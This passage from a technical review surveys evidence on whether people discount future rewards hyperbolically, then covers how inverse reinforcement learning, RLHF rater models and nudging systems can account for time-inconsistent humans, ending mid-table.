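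- People who planned to wait for a larger reward switch to a smaller one as it draws near.

Only the switch is direct evidence of time inconsistency, because a researcher can obtain the other two findings in a single session, without checking whether people later change their minds.

### Falling rates and fitted curves

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which correspond to interest rates of about 345, 120 and 19 percent a year. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives Thaler's results for another set of delays. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years, and the rates again fell, from 277 percent to 139 and then 63.

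These answers are incompatible with a constant discount rate, but they don't fit the hyperbolic formula well either. Someone who is indifferent between $15 now and $X after t years has k = (X/15 − 1)/t, so k is 4 for the one-month answer, 2.3 for the one-year answer and 0.57 for the ten-year answer. If k were 4 for all three delays, people would have asked for $615 after ten years instead of $100.

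The psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson use a more flexible curve, 1/(1 + kt)ˢ, the same family that Schultheis and colleagues study. With k = 12 and s = 0.41, it predicts answers of about $20, $43 and $107. These are much closer, although a curve with two adjustable numbers should come close to three data points.

Kirby (1997), in *Bidding on the Future*, had people bid their own money for delayed rewards in sealed auctions. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so nobody gained by bidding less than the reward was worth to them. The hyperbola fitted the bids better than the exponential curve for 59 of the 67 participants. Discount rates also fell as the reward grew for 62 of the 67. Neither formula allows for this, because γ and k don't depend on the size of a reward. The effect of reward size may also explain part of Thaler's result, since the sums people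 named for long delays were larger.

People's preferences can also depend on whether they choose or bid. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, found that people preferred the smaller, sooner reward when they chose between two, but bid more for the larger, later one. A discount function that fits someone's bids may therefore predict their choices badly.

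Many experiments seem to show preference reversals. According to Ainslie (1991), most adults say they would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma found in 1995 that 82 percent of people chose a smaller sum now over a larger one four weeks later, but only 37 percent did so when both were delayed by another 26 weeks. In the same year, Kirby and Richard Herrnstein reported such reversals in 34 of 36 people.

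In these experiments, people compared near and distant pairs of rewards from the same point in time. Their answers violate stationarity, but that alone doesn't show that anyone will change their mind. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, give the example of a boy who wants to buy his girlfriend a birthday present in three weeks. He may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, and $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks. He has no reason to change either preference later.

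### Asking the same people again

To find out whether people change their minds, a researcher has to ask them twice. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students came to class every week anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them no extra trouble, and they had some reason to trust that it would arrive. Each student indicated how much she would need in order to wait one more week for $100, in three situations:

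- A: in week 0, with the $100 available immediately
- B: in week 0, with the $100 available in week 4
- C: in week 4, with the $100 available immediately

B and C are about the same payments on the same dates, so a time-consistent student gives the same answer to both. A hyperbolic discounter who applies her discount function afresh gives the same answer to A and C, and a lower one to B. A few students in each class received real money for one of their $100 choices, and the others received it for similar choices about $10. Halevy ran a second experiment with a delay of five weeks instead of four.

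| Answers | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 35% | 37% |
| A and C the same, B different | 10% | 10% |
| A and B the same, C different | 21% | 20% |
| B and C the same, A different | 13% | 5% |
| All three different | 21% | 27% |

Nearly half of the students were time consistent, and well over half were if we ignore differences of up to $1. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 showed the exact pattern that hyperbolic discounting predicts, and ignoring differences of up to $1 doesn't raise these numbers.

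A conventional experiment would have asked only A and B. With the students in Halevy's first experiment, it would have classified 66 as consistent, though 25 of them later changed their answers, and the other 51 as inconsistent, though 15 of them later kept to theirs. It would have misclassified about a third of the students.

Most of the students who changed their minds became less patient, as hyperbolic discounting predicts: 37 of 61 in the first experiment and 22 of 34 in the second. Halevy notes that neither result differs significantly from an even split. But in the pooled results, 59 of 95 students became less patient, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. Some of these students may have become less patient because they needed cash. In the first experiment, 18 of the 37 had turned down every later payment on at least one of the lists that offered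 $100 immediately.

In two experiments by email, Read and colleagues found no tendency for people to switch to the smaller, sooner reward as it approached. In the first, 128 people chose between pairs of sums a week apart, such as £20 and £21, and chose again as the dates approached. On the first day, 47 percent took the sooner sum when it was available within a day, compared with 38 or 39 percent when it was at least a week away. This difference is consistent with hyperbolic discounting, but the same people did not become noticeably more likely to take a given sum as it came closer. In the second experiment, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five, and chose again when the $20 certificate was due.

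They compare their results with three earlier experiments. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered patients in a substance abuse programme money on Friday or 25 percent more on Monday. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler tested MBA students in class. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week in advance, and again just before they received it. Here are the numbers of switches in each direction, with those from Halevy's two experiments. Some people made more than one pair of choices.

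| People and rewards | Switches to the sooner or less healthy option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, money | 26 | 4 |
| MBA students, money | 29 | 66 |
| Email respondents, £20 to £24 | 44 | 42 |
| Email respondents, gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy's students, $100 or slightly more | 59 | 36 |
| Snackers, junk food or fruit | 70 | 5 |

The results of the money experiments vary widely, and Read and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains some of the difference. The patients may have encouraged one another to take cash for the weekend, while the MBA students, who were studying negotiation, may have persuaded one another to choose the better return. The patients could also revise their choices later, so they may not have taken the first ones very seriously. In the two email experiments, people decided alone. Read and colleagues estimate that between 43 and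 58 percent of switches in that setting go towards the sooner sum, so a small present bias remains possible.

### Why measured rates might fall

Thaler's delays all began immediately, so his ten-year delay included his one-year delay. This matters if people discount subadditively, meaning that they discount more over a period when they consider it in parts than when they consider it whole. Suppose someone gives a reward 80 percent of its value for a one-year delay, whether that year starts now or a year from now. Exponential discounting would leave 64 percent after a two-year delay. If she gives it 75 percent instead, her annual discount rate seems to fall from 20 percent to about 13 percent, even though she discounts the second year as much as the first when she considers it alone.

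*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) tested for this in three experiments. All three showed strong subadditive discounting, and none showed that people discount less over later periods of the same length. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) found the same subadditivity when people named matching amounts instead of choosing between options. It also found weak evidence that people became more patient at longer delays, but Read and Roelofsma thought subadditivity alone might account for it. Subadditivity could explain much of Thaler's pattern, but not why 82 percent of people took the sooner sum in one of Keren and Roelofsma's pairs and 37 percent in the other, since the gap between the sooner and later sums was the same in both pairs.

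Distrust is another possible explanation, because an unknown risk that a promised payment won't come can produce a falling discount rate without any inconsistency. Telling people that the payment is certain may not remove their distrust. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* cites experiments in which people behaved as if delayed rewards were uncertain even when the experimenter implied they weren't. Halevy suggests that the students who gave the same answer to B and C but a different one to A may have allowed for such a risk. But only about half of them were less patient about the immediate payment. The others may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term.

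To remove the effects of trust and inconvenience, experimenters often delay even the earliest payment by a day to a week. But if people are impatient only about what they can have immediately, the delay also removes the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

A person's need for cash can change too. Students who have run out of money may take $100 now over $110 next week without being impatient about anything else. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) concludes that when people are short of cash, a violation of either stationarity or time consistency is not enough on its own to identify hyperbolic discounting. An experimenter needs to measure both, as Halevy did.

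The curvature of utility affects the level of the estimated discount rates more than their decline. Most calculations assume that $20 is twice as good as $10. If utility instead grows with the square root of money, Thaler's rates are halved, to about 173, 60 and 9 percent, but they still fall by the same proportion. Economists who estimated curvature and discounting together for a representative sample of 413 Danish adults found an average exponential rate of only 5.6 percent a year and no evidence of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

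Some of the decline may be a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who thinks of 5 percent interest as 5 percent of the original sum each year, without compounding, will discount a payment t years away by 1/(1 + 0.05t). That is the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.05, and impatience plays no part in it. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea tested a similar idea in *Complexity and Time* by asking people to value sums that shrank by a fixed percentage several times but involved no delay. The same hyperbolic pattern appeared, and people who made larger errors in this task also behaved more hyperbolically when the delays were real. Much of the pattern can therefore arise because people find it hard to work out what a delayed sum is worth. Random error can also produce reversals, but it should produce them in both directions, as in the email experiments.

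### Money, food and effort

The shift in the snack experiment is much stronger than in most of the experiments with money, though only slightly stronger than among Ainslie and Haendel's patients. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a systematic review, describes the snack result as consistent with hyperbolic discounting if the benefits of healthy food arrive later. Read and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody measured when people enjoyed the benefits of either food, and because the sight or smell of food can create a desire for it that has little to do with delay. For example, someone in an odourless room might choose fruit over bacon, then change his mind if he smelled bacon frying, even if the bacon would take longer to arrive.

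New information can have the same effect. Many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour, and researchers have often cited this as an example of hyperbolic discounting. But almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain. One participant in the gift-certificate experiment explained that she was in no hurry at first but later remembered her husband's birthday.

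There is good reason to expect more present bias with food or work than with money, because people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient she is to consume. But borrowing and saving don't let her move the pleasure of eating a snack or the tedium of an hour's work to another time.

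In 2012, James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger developed a method that lets people divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date instead of choosing only one. How the division changes with the interest rate helps to separate discounting from the curvature of utility. Halevy reports that when even the earliest payment came after a short delay, 17 percent of their participants were more patient about later periods than about earlier ones.

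In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger used this kind of method to compare choices about money with choices about effort. Participants decided in advance how to divide work between dates and later decided again. On average, they were time inconsistent about effort but not about money.

Halevy doubts that effort explains the difference. Participants made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and later ones online, and the random rule for choosing which decision counted may itself have caused inconsistency. A second experiment removed the differences in location and payment rule between the groups, but advance and later decisions about effort then differed significantly only at high interest rates, where postponing work meant doing considerably more of it. These are reasonable objections to the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the snack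 experiment and the argument about saving and borrowing.

### How much people differ

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants chose between a hypothetical sum now, worth about a tenth of the average monthly household income, and 10 percent more in a year. In the United States, the choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 then saw later payments of $600 and $750, while those who waited saw $510 and $505. Other questions tested for patterns such as present bias, defined here as being more patient about the same one-year wait when it began a year later.

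On a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19, the average score was 10.3. Japan had the lowest national average, 7.1, and Argentina the highest, 14.1. But differences between countries explained at most 20 percent of the variation in scores and only 8 percent of the variation in present bias, so a modeller can infer little about how a person discounts from where she lives. Discounting was strongest where inflation was extreme, which is sensible when money is losing its value.

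Present bias appeared in every country but affected well under half of participants. Only 10.7 percent discounted subadditively, although Ruggeri and colleagues used a stricter criterion for that pattern than for the others. They also found slightly more present bias in richer countries. This may be partly because people who always take the immediate sum can't show a reversal, and such people are more common where finances are worse. Since everyone answered only once, the survey is good evidence of how widespread falling discount rates are, but not of how often people abandon their plans.

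The choices in the survey imply very different values of k. An American who would wait a year for $505 instead of taking $500 now has a k of at most 0.01 per year, while one who would take the $500 over $750 in a year has a k of at least 0.5. A standard questionnaire that Kirby designed covers a similarly wide range. Someone who is indifferent between $54 today and $55 in 117 days has k ≈ 0.00016 per day, and someone who is indifferent between $55 today and $75 in 61 days has k ≈ 0.006, nearly 40 times as much.

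On average, the students in Halevy's study would wait a week for about $3.70 on top of $100, which gives k ≈ 0.005 per day. The lists they chose from stopped at $110, so the true average may be higher. Thaler's one-month answer gives k ≈ 0.011. Using k = 1 with daily steps is convenient for examples, but it is about 90 to 190 times too high for choices like these.

Whether a person's k counts as stable depends on how precisely we need to know it. *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a paper on how people commit themselves to plans, describes individual discount functions as generally stable over time. The difference between patient and impatient people may be stable in this way. But when Halevy asked students the question about an immediate $100 again four weeks later, only 45 percent gave the same answer, and 57 percent came within $1 of their first answer. The average extra amount they wanted had risen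 by about a third.

### What a modeller may assume

Exponential discounting with random errors and a changing need for cash is a sensible starting point for modest sums of money. A hyperbola often fits one-off valuations better, so a modeller who only wants to predict those can use one, preferably with the extra power s. But a good fit to those valuations doesn't justify predicting that someone will abandon her savings plan. The discount rate should also depend on the size of the sum, because a rate estimated from small purchases will overstate her impatience about her pension.

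For food, exercise and tedious work, present bias deserves much more weight. The quasi-hyperbolic form is probably the better choice because it separates the pull of immediate rewards from patience about everything later. The money studies also give it some support, since Collins notes that measured discount factors show no relationship with the time horizon if we exclude studies with horizons of a year or less. The modeller should still allow β to equal 1, since many people are consistent. In the studies that Halevy lists, the share of people who discount less over later periods ranges from 17 to 54 percent.

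The evidence about sophistication is weaker, and some of it comes from studies of commitment devices. Halevy cites one study in which 35 percent of people took up a pay scheme that committed them to their work, and another in which 11 percent of smokers opened a savings account to help them quit. Those who declined might have been naive, but they might also have been consistent or wanted to keep their options open. Studies that estimate awareness directly usually find that people foresee part of their inconsistency. A modeller should therefore treat the degree of awareness as unknown rather than assume that everyone is either fully naive or fully sophisticated.

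An assistant that sees both a person's plans and what she later does has better evidence than most of these experiments provide. If she repeatedly books a gym session on Monday and cancels it on Thursday, present bias becomes a plausible explanation, though a single cancellation could just as easily be due to a cold.

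## Modelling a demonstrator who discounts hyperbolically

When someone buys a gym membership and then stays home, an observer has to infer what she wants from two actions that seem to conflict. Suppose the observer knows that the membership has a reward of −1 and exercising has a reward of −16, but doesn't know the size of the later benefit, B. If she discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, she buys the membership only if B is above about 19 and then stays home only if B is below about 17.8, so no value of B fits both actions. If she is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, both actions fit any B between 27, above which she buys the membership, and 32, below which she stays home.

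A sophisticated discounter with k = 1 would buy only if B were above 32, and would then exercise, so no value of B fits her either. The observer therefore has to determine both how steeply she discounts and how she acts on her inconsistent preferences.

Most methods avoid contradictions by assuming that people make random errors. A common version is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(α × value). With α = 0 the person acts at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

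With α = 1, an exponential model fits the two gym actions best if B is small, so that buying the membership was a mistake that cost her only 1 and going home was sensible. The two actions together then have a probability of about 0.27, whatever γ is. Under a naive model with k = 1 and B = 30, they have a probability of about 0.50. The difference is small for one membership, but if she repeats the pattern five times, the record is about 22 times as probable under the naive model as under the exponential one. An observer who considers only exponential discounting, and keeps α at 1, would become more and more certain that she gets little from exercise.

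### Two routes to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an inference method that allows for such biases. One example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats her lapses as random noise might predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

The test case is a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. The shortest route to the cafe passes one donut branch. The other branch is slightly closer to the starting point, but in a different direction.

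Some invented numbers show how the routes differ. Let a donut bring 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, and let the cafe bring 4 and then 7. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the options might have these values at the start:

| Option | Steps to arrival | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe, direct route | 11 | 0.87 |
| Cafe, longer route | 13 | 0.75 |
| First donut branch | 8 | 0.71 |
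| Second donut branch | 9 | 0.64 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off on the direct route to the cafe. One step before the second donut branch, she values the donut at about 3.67 and the cafe at 2.4, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that the direct route would end at the second donut branch, so she takes the longer route and reaches the cafe. If the longer route were closed, she would go to the first donut branch, because she would end up with a donut anyway and that branch is closer.

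Alice's path is hard to explain with consistent preferences. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the first branch, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

Evans and colleagues describe both people with one formula. The expected utility of action a in state s, when the action lies d steps in the future, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the utility of the step itself, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. When she actually acts, d is 0. The naive person predicts a′ by using the delay d + 1, as if her later self would still see things from today. The sophisticated person predicts it by using a delay of 0, which is how her later self will in fact choose.

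### Inferring rewards and biases together

The observer doesn't know in advance that Alice is naive, so Evans and colleagues infer her type along with her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her discount parameter k and her noise parameter α. Her type can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. For every combination on a grid of values, they calculate how probable the observed path would be and multiply this by the combination's prior probability. The prior is uniform within set limits, so all the values of each unknown start out equally probable.

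For Alice's path, the method infers that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards the cafe. But it can't be worth too much more, or she would have walked past the donut branch. This two-sided limit is like the range from 27 to 32 in the gym example.

Beth's path allows other explanations. The longer route passes the Noodle Shop, and if that shop was closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the cafe. Her utility for noodles could explain the route only if she believed the shop was open. If she was instead avoiding the temptation of a donut, only some combinations of k and utility for the cafe fit her path. She could have taken the direct route safely if her utility for the cafe was very high and her k was low, and she would have gone straight for a donut if her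 utility for the cafe was low.

The full method differs most clearly from the standard approach in an example with three meals by the same person. She eats donuts twice and once takes Beth's long route to the cafe. The standard model, which assumes time consistency, infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the long detour as an error. The full method gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, though this rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

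Evans and colleagues compared such conclusions with the judgements of human observers, because simulated paths can't show whether the conclusions are right about real people. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's path, after seeing two of her earlier meals that suggested she preferred the cafe. For Alice, they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation, and for Beth, to explanations about avoiding it.

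In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the two paths without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the person didn't know which restaurants were open, or preferred one branch to the other. The method ranked the explanations similarly. Naive or sophisticated discounting explains these paths only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, so a single path isn't strong evidence for either.

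In the third experiment, 50 people saw all three meals, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as close to the method's 59 percent. But 54 percent of 50 is 27 people, a bare majority, and the two percentages measure different things. The 59 percent is a single observer's confidence, while the 54 percent is the share of observers who reached a conclusion. The people judging could also be wrong, and Evans and colleagues make it a priority to find some other standard for testing such methods.

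### When a known bias helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased demonstrator is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows what the bias is.

In the gym example, suppose B is 20, 30 or 40. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 buys a membership and exercises in all three cases, so her behaviour doesn't help an observer tell which value is correct. A naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 stays at home if B is 20, buys a membership but doesn't use it if B is 30, and exercises if B is 40. An observer who knows her k and that she is naive can therefore infer B exactly. If she is sophisticated instead, the observer can tell only whether B is 40.

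Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people with many kinds of bias, such as misjudging probabilities, being overly optimistic, or looking only a few steps ahead. The main test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions each. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. With enough data, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect rationality did, for at least one strength of the bias.

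In a driving simulation, for example, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they favoured speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged into the lane similarly under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. When she planned only three or five steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made her overtake by leaving the road. With a three-step horizon, the observer's uncertainty fell by half, about as much as if it had ruled out two of the four reward functions.

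These results mostly concern impatience and are weaker evidence about the shape of the discount function. Some of the simulated impatient people discounted exponentially with a low γ. Chan and colleagues included a form of hyperbolic discounting, but in their formula the amount of discounting depends on the size of the future value, not on how far away it is. Schultheis and colleagues note that formulas of this kind can't be used to recover a particular discount function from behaviour.

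### What a wrong model costs

The benefit disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that every simulated person was rational apart from softmax noise. The observer would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

In one of their examples, a person in a grid world takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one. The same mistake can happen in the gym example. If B is 20, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 stays at home, and an observer that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that B is below about 19. The observer has ruled out the true value, and more evidence of the same kind will only make it more confident.

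The model doesn't have to be perfect, though. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed number of planning steps, did better than one who assumed none. This suggests that a rough estimate of a demonstrator's unknown k may be enough to avoid the worst errors, although getting the full benefit of a known bias still takes a precise model. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, mostly in very small environments.

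Another option is to learn the bias from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this because nobody has a complete list of human biases. Their examples include naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Chan and colleagues report that the method gave very little benefit over assuming noisy rationality, and that Shah's group attributed this to their neural network being more brittle than exact planning.

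Several demonstrators with a common goal can make the task easier. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share one reward function but have different discount factors, such as users of a health app who set goals for less than a year, for one to two years, or for longer. Their method looks for a single reward function that explains everyone's behaviour and a separate γ for each person. It assumes that every expert discounts exponentially, so it allows for differences in patience but not for changes of mind.

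### Estimating the discount function from choices

If the observer already knows the rewards, it can estimate the discount function instead. Schultheis and colleagues do this from the times when a person switches from one action to another. She prefers the first action until the switch and the second after it, so the two must have equal value when she switches.

For a simple case, suppose a person can always choose between 6 now and 10 two steps later, and discounts because of an unknown risk, as in Sozou's account. After s steps without mishap, she values the 10 at

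10 × (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + 2))

This equals 6 when s = 3 − 1/k. If after two steps she switches from taking the 6 to waiting, her k must be 1. If she switches after two and a half steps, her k must be 2.

In larger problems, no such formula is available, so Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the values under a guessed discount function. They then measure the gap between the two actions' values at each observed switch. A second network estimates how the values would change if the discount function's parameters changed slightly. The gaps and these estimates together determine the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Schultheis and colleagues use this method to fit the broader, two-parameter hyperbolic function described earlier.

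They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a person either spends her income or invests it to earn interest later. In the other, she moves a point along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. They added random errors to the switching times and evaluated many pairs of parameters. The mismatch in value was low near the true pair, and the suggested adjustments mostly pointed towards it. They had not yet applied the method to human choices.

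The method is also hard to use on someone like the gym member. It counts delays from a fixed start, so the simulated person becomes more patient as the risk seems to fall. In the investment task, she first spends and later invests. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but Alice reverses in the opposite direction, becoming less patient as the donut gets closer. To fit her choices, the method would need a model that restarts the delay at every step.

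The method also depends on knowing the rewards. In the simple case above, a switch after two steps fits k = 1 if the later reward is 10, but it fits k = 2 equally well if the later reward is 10.8. An observer who knows neither k nor the reward would need other evidence to tell which pair is correct.

### Raters who compare clips of behaviour

Many AI systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to her choices. Most such algorithms assume that she tends to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards.

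Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, warn that the rater may also discount, and that an observer can't see how. Suppose one segment gives a reward of 5 at its first step and the other gives a reward of 8 at its third. The second has the larger sum of rewards, but a rater with k = 1 who counts delays from the start of the segment values it at only 8/3 ≈ 2.67, so she picks the first. An algorithm that assumes she doesn't discount will wrongly infer that the first segment has the larger sum.

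Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would work best if the algorithm used the rater's own discounting, both to infer the reward function and to train a policy on it. They are sceptical of fixing some γ below 1 for the inference, because people don't usually discount exponentially. They make an exception for people trained to discount that way, for instance in some financial work. They also suggest that hyperbolic values, approximated by averaging over many exponential ones, might be suitable for interpreting raters' comparisons. They call this advice speculative because nobody had yet studied the question rigorously. It is also unclear whether people discount within a clip of a few seconds as they do when waiting for money or food.

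### Deciding when to nudge

A hyperbolic model is harder to compute with than an exponential one. How much an observer loses by using the exponential model instead depends on what the observer uses it for. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that only has to decide when to nudge a person towards a goal and doesn't need to infer rewards. For example, a health app might remind someone why her physiotherapy matters.

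In the model, the person moves through a small network of states. One final state is the goal, with a reward of 1, and the other final states are distractors with smaller rewards, such as watching television. Each step may also carry a small burden. The person discounts hyperbolically, so she may settle for a nearby distractor. A nudge lowers her k for one step, then it returns to its usual value.

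The AI can fail to send a nudge she needs, because it wrongly predicts that she will reach the goal by herself, or it can send one she doesn't need. Moore and colleagues consider a missed nudge worse, because she then fails to reach the goal, while an unnecessary nudge only annoys her. They therefore look for an exponential model with which the AI never misses a necessary nudge and sends as few unnecessary ones as possible.

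Their answer is

γ = 1/(1 + k)

The value γ = 1/(1 + k) is the hyperbolic step ratio at a delay of zero, where the ratio is lowest. For each step by which the goal is further away than the distractor, the hyperbolic person discounts the goal's value by at most the share that an exponential person with this γ would. So whenever the real person would choose the distractor, the exponential model predicts that she will. Moore and colleagues also derive, for each state, a higher γ that would still be safe, but to use it the AI would have to know the distances to the goal and the distractor. Using 1/(1 + k) covers the worst case and requires knowing only k.

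To prove that the AI misses nothing, Moore and colleagues consider two reasons it might hold back. It might expect her to reach the goal anyway, which the choice of γ rules out. Or it might expect the nudge to fail. To rule this out, they have the AI assume that a nudge stops her discounting entirely, in which case she would always choose the larger reward. They also assume that the result of each action is certain, that the steps carry no burden, and that she makes no random errors. They consider no other reason for holding back, so they implicitly assume that the benefits of a necessary nudge outweigh its drawbacks.

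### The mean hazard rate

An older way to replace a hyperbolic discounter with an exponential one starts from Sozou's account of discounting as an unknown risk. The average hazard rate in that account is k, and an agent that faced exactly this rate would discount with

γ = e^(−k)

Moore and colleagues prove that this choice, known as the mean hazard rate, also never misses a necessary nudge. But e^(−k) is always smaller than 1/(1 + k), so using it makes the person seem less patient and leads to more unnecessary nudges. 1/(1 + k) is the average chance that a reward survives the first step, while e^(−k) is the chance that it survives at the average risk. The average chance is higher because low risks raise it more than high risks reduce it.

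The table compares the models for a person with k = 1. She can take a distractor immediately or wait for the goal, and each cell gives the goal's present value and the resulting choice.

| Distractor and wait for the goal | Real person, k = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.5 | γ = e^(−k) ≈ 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, one step | 0.50, goal | 0.90, goal | 0.50, goal | 0.37, distractor |
| 0.2, three steps | 0.25, goal | 0.73, goal | 0.13, distractor | 0.05, distractor |
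| 0.3, three steps | 0.25, distractor | 0.73, goal | 0.13, distractor | 0.05, distractor |

An AI that assumes γ = 0.9 doesn't send the nudge needed in the last row. An AI that assumes γ = 0.5 sends it, but also sends an unneeded nudge in the second row. An AI that assumes γ ≈ 0.37 sends it too, but also sends unneeded nudges in the first and second rows.

The gap between the two safe choices matters mainly for very impatient people. They are about 0.17 and 0.007 at k = 5, but both are about 0.995 at k = 0.005 per day, which is roughly the figure for Halevy's students. At that lower k, either choice would understate the person's patience about distant goals, giving a benefit a year away a weight of about 0.16, compared with 0.35 under hyperbolic discounting.

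### Results in simulation

Moore and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 random MDPs with 8 to 20 states, and ran each five times. The simulated people had a k between 0.1 and 5, felt a burden at each step and sometimes made errors. The AI received a reward of 1 when the person reached the goal, a penalty of 1 when she reached a distractor, and a small penalty for each nudge. It knew her k in most comparisons but had 100 episodes to learn where her actions led. Every episode began in a state where the best policy was to nudge.

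The hyperbolic model averaged the values from 500 exponential models, following Fedus and colleagues. When the AI knew the transitions, this model performed as well as an ideal one with full information. When the AI had to learn them, the exponential models did better, even though the people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted the people's values more accurately, but its occasional errors more often led it to miss a necessary nudge. Averaging more exponential models, up to 2,000, didn't help, and the hyperbolic approach took several orders of magnitude more computation.

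Of the two safe formulas, 1/(1 + k) did better overall, and its advantage grew with k. The mean hazard rate did slightly better for people with a very small k. Raising γ by 0.2 above 1/(1 + k) led to more missed nudges and lower rewards. Nudging at every step missed no nudges, but its rewards were low. About 80 percent of its decisions counted as unnecessary nudges, compared with 7.5 percent for the mean hazard rate.

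An AI that learned γ from behaviour did worse than one that used 1/(1 + k), especially in the early episodes. The gap shrank when the goal was further away, because a higher γ then described the person better. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with 1/(1 + k) and adjusting it as evidence accumulates.

The comparison between exponential and hyperbolic models isn't quite fair. The AIs with a fixed γ also assumed that a nudge would have the greatest possible effect, while the hyperbolic one used the true effect, which was often smaller. Part of the exponential models' success may therefore come from overestimating the effect of nudges. A hyperbolic model with the same assumption might also have missed fewer nudges. The scoring also favoured caution, because it penalised letting someone reach a distractor instead of the goal far more than one extra nudge.

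All the people were simulated, and the tasks were small, with one goal and one distractor. Moore and colleagues also left out preference reversals, because their simulated people don't revise their plans as time passes. The model therefore can't represent someone who sincerely intends to exercise on Thursday and then cancels, or an AI that encourages her to commit in advance. The AI would also need an estimate of k. A questionnaire such as Kirby's can provide one for money, but that estimate may be a poor guide to how she discounts exercise.

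Moore and colleagues wonder whether a well-chosen γ would also be good enough for inverse reinforcement learning. However, a γ that is too low or too high can mislead an observer who is inferring rewards. In the earlier example, a walk costs 4 now and brings a benefit B five steps later. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 accepts it if B is above 24, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.5 believes that she accepts only if B is above 128. If she refuses, the observer concludes that B is below 128, which is true but nearly useless. If she accepts because B is 30, the observer overestimates the benefit at least fourfold. If the observer assumes γ = 0.9, her refusals are misleading instead.

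## Why such demonstrations do not settle the exponential policy

An observer with exactly the right model of a person may still be unable to tell which exponential policy would serve her best. This is true even if it knows that she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, knows how noisy her choices are, and has watched her make one choice so many times that it knows precisely how often she picks each option.

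Her choice is between a reward now and a reward one step later. She gives the later reward half its full weight, so two very different pairs of rewards can look the same in her behaviour:

| Rewards | Her values | Gap | Values with γ = 0.9 | Better choice with γ = 0.9 |
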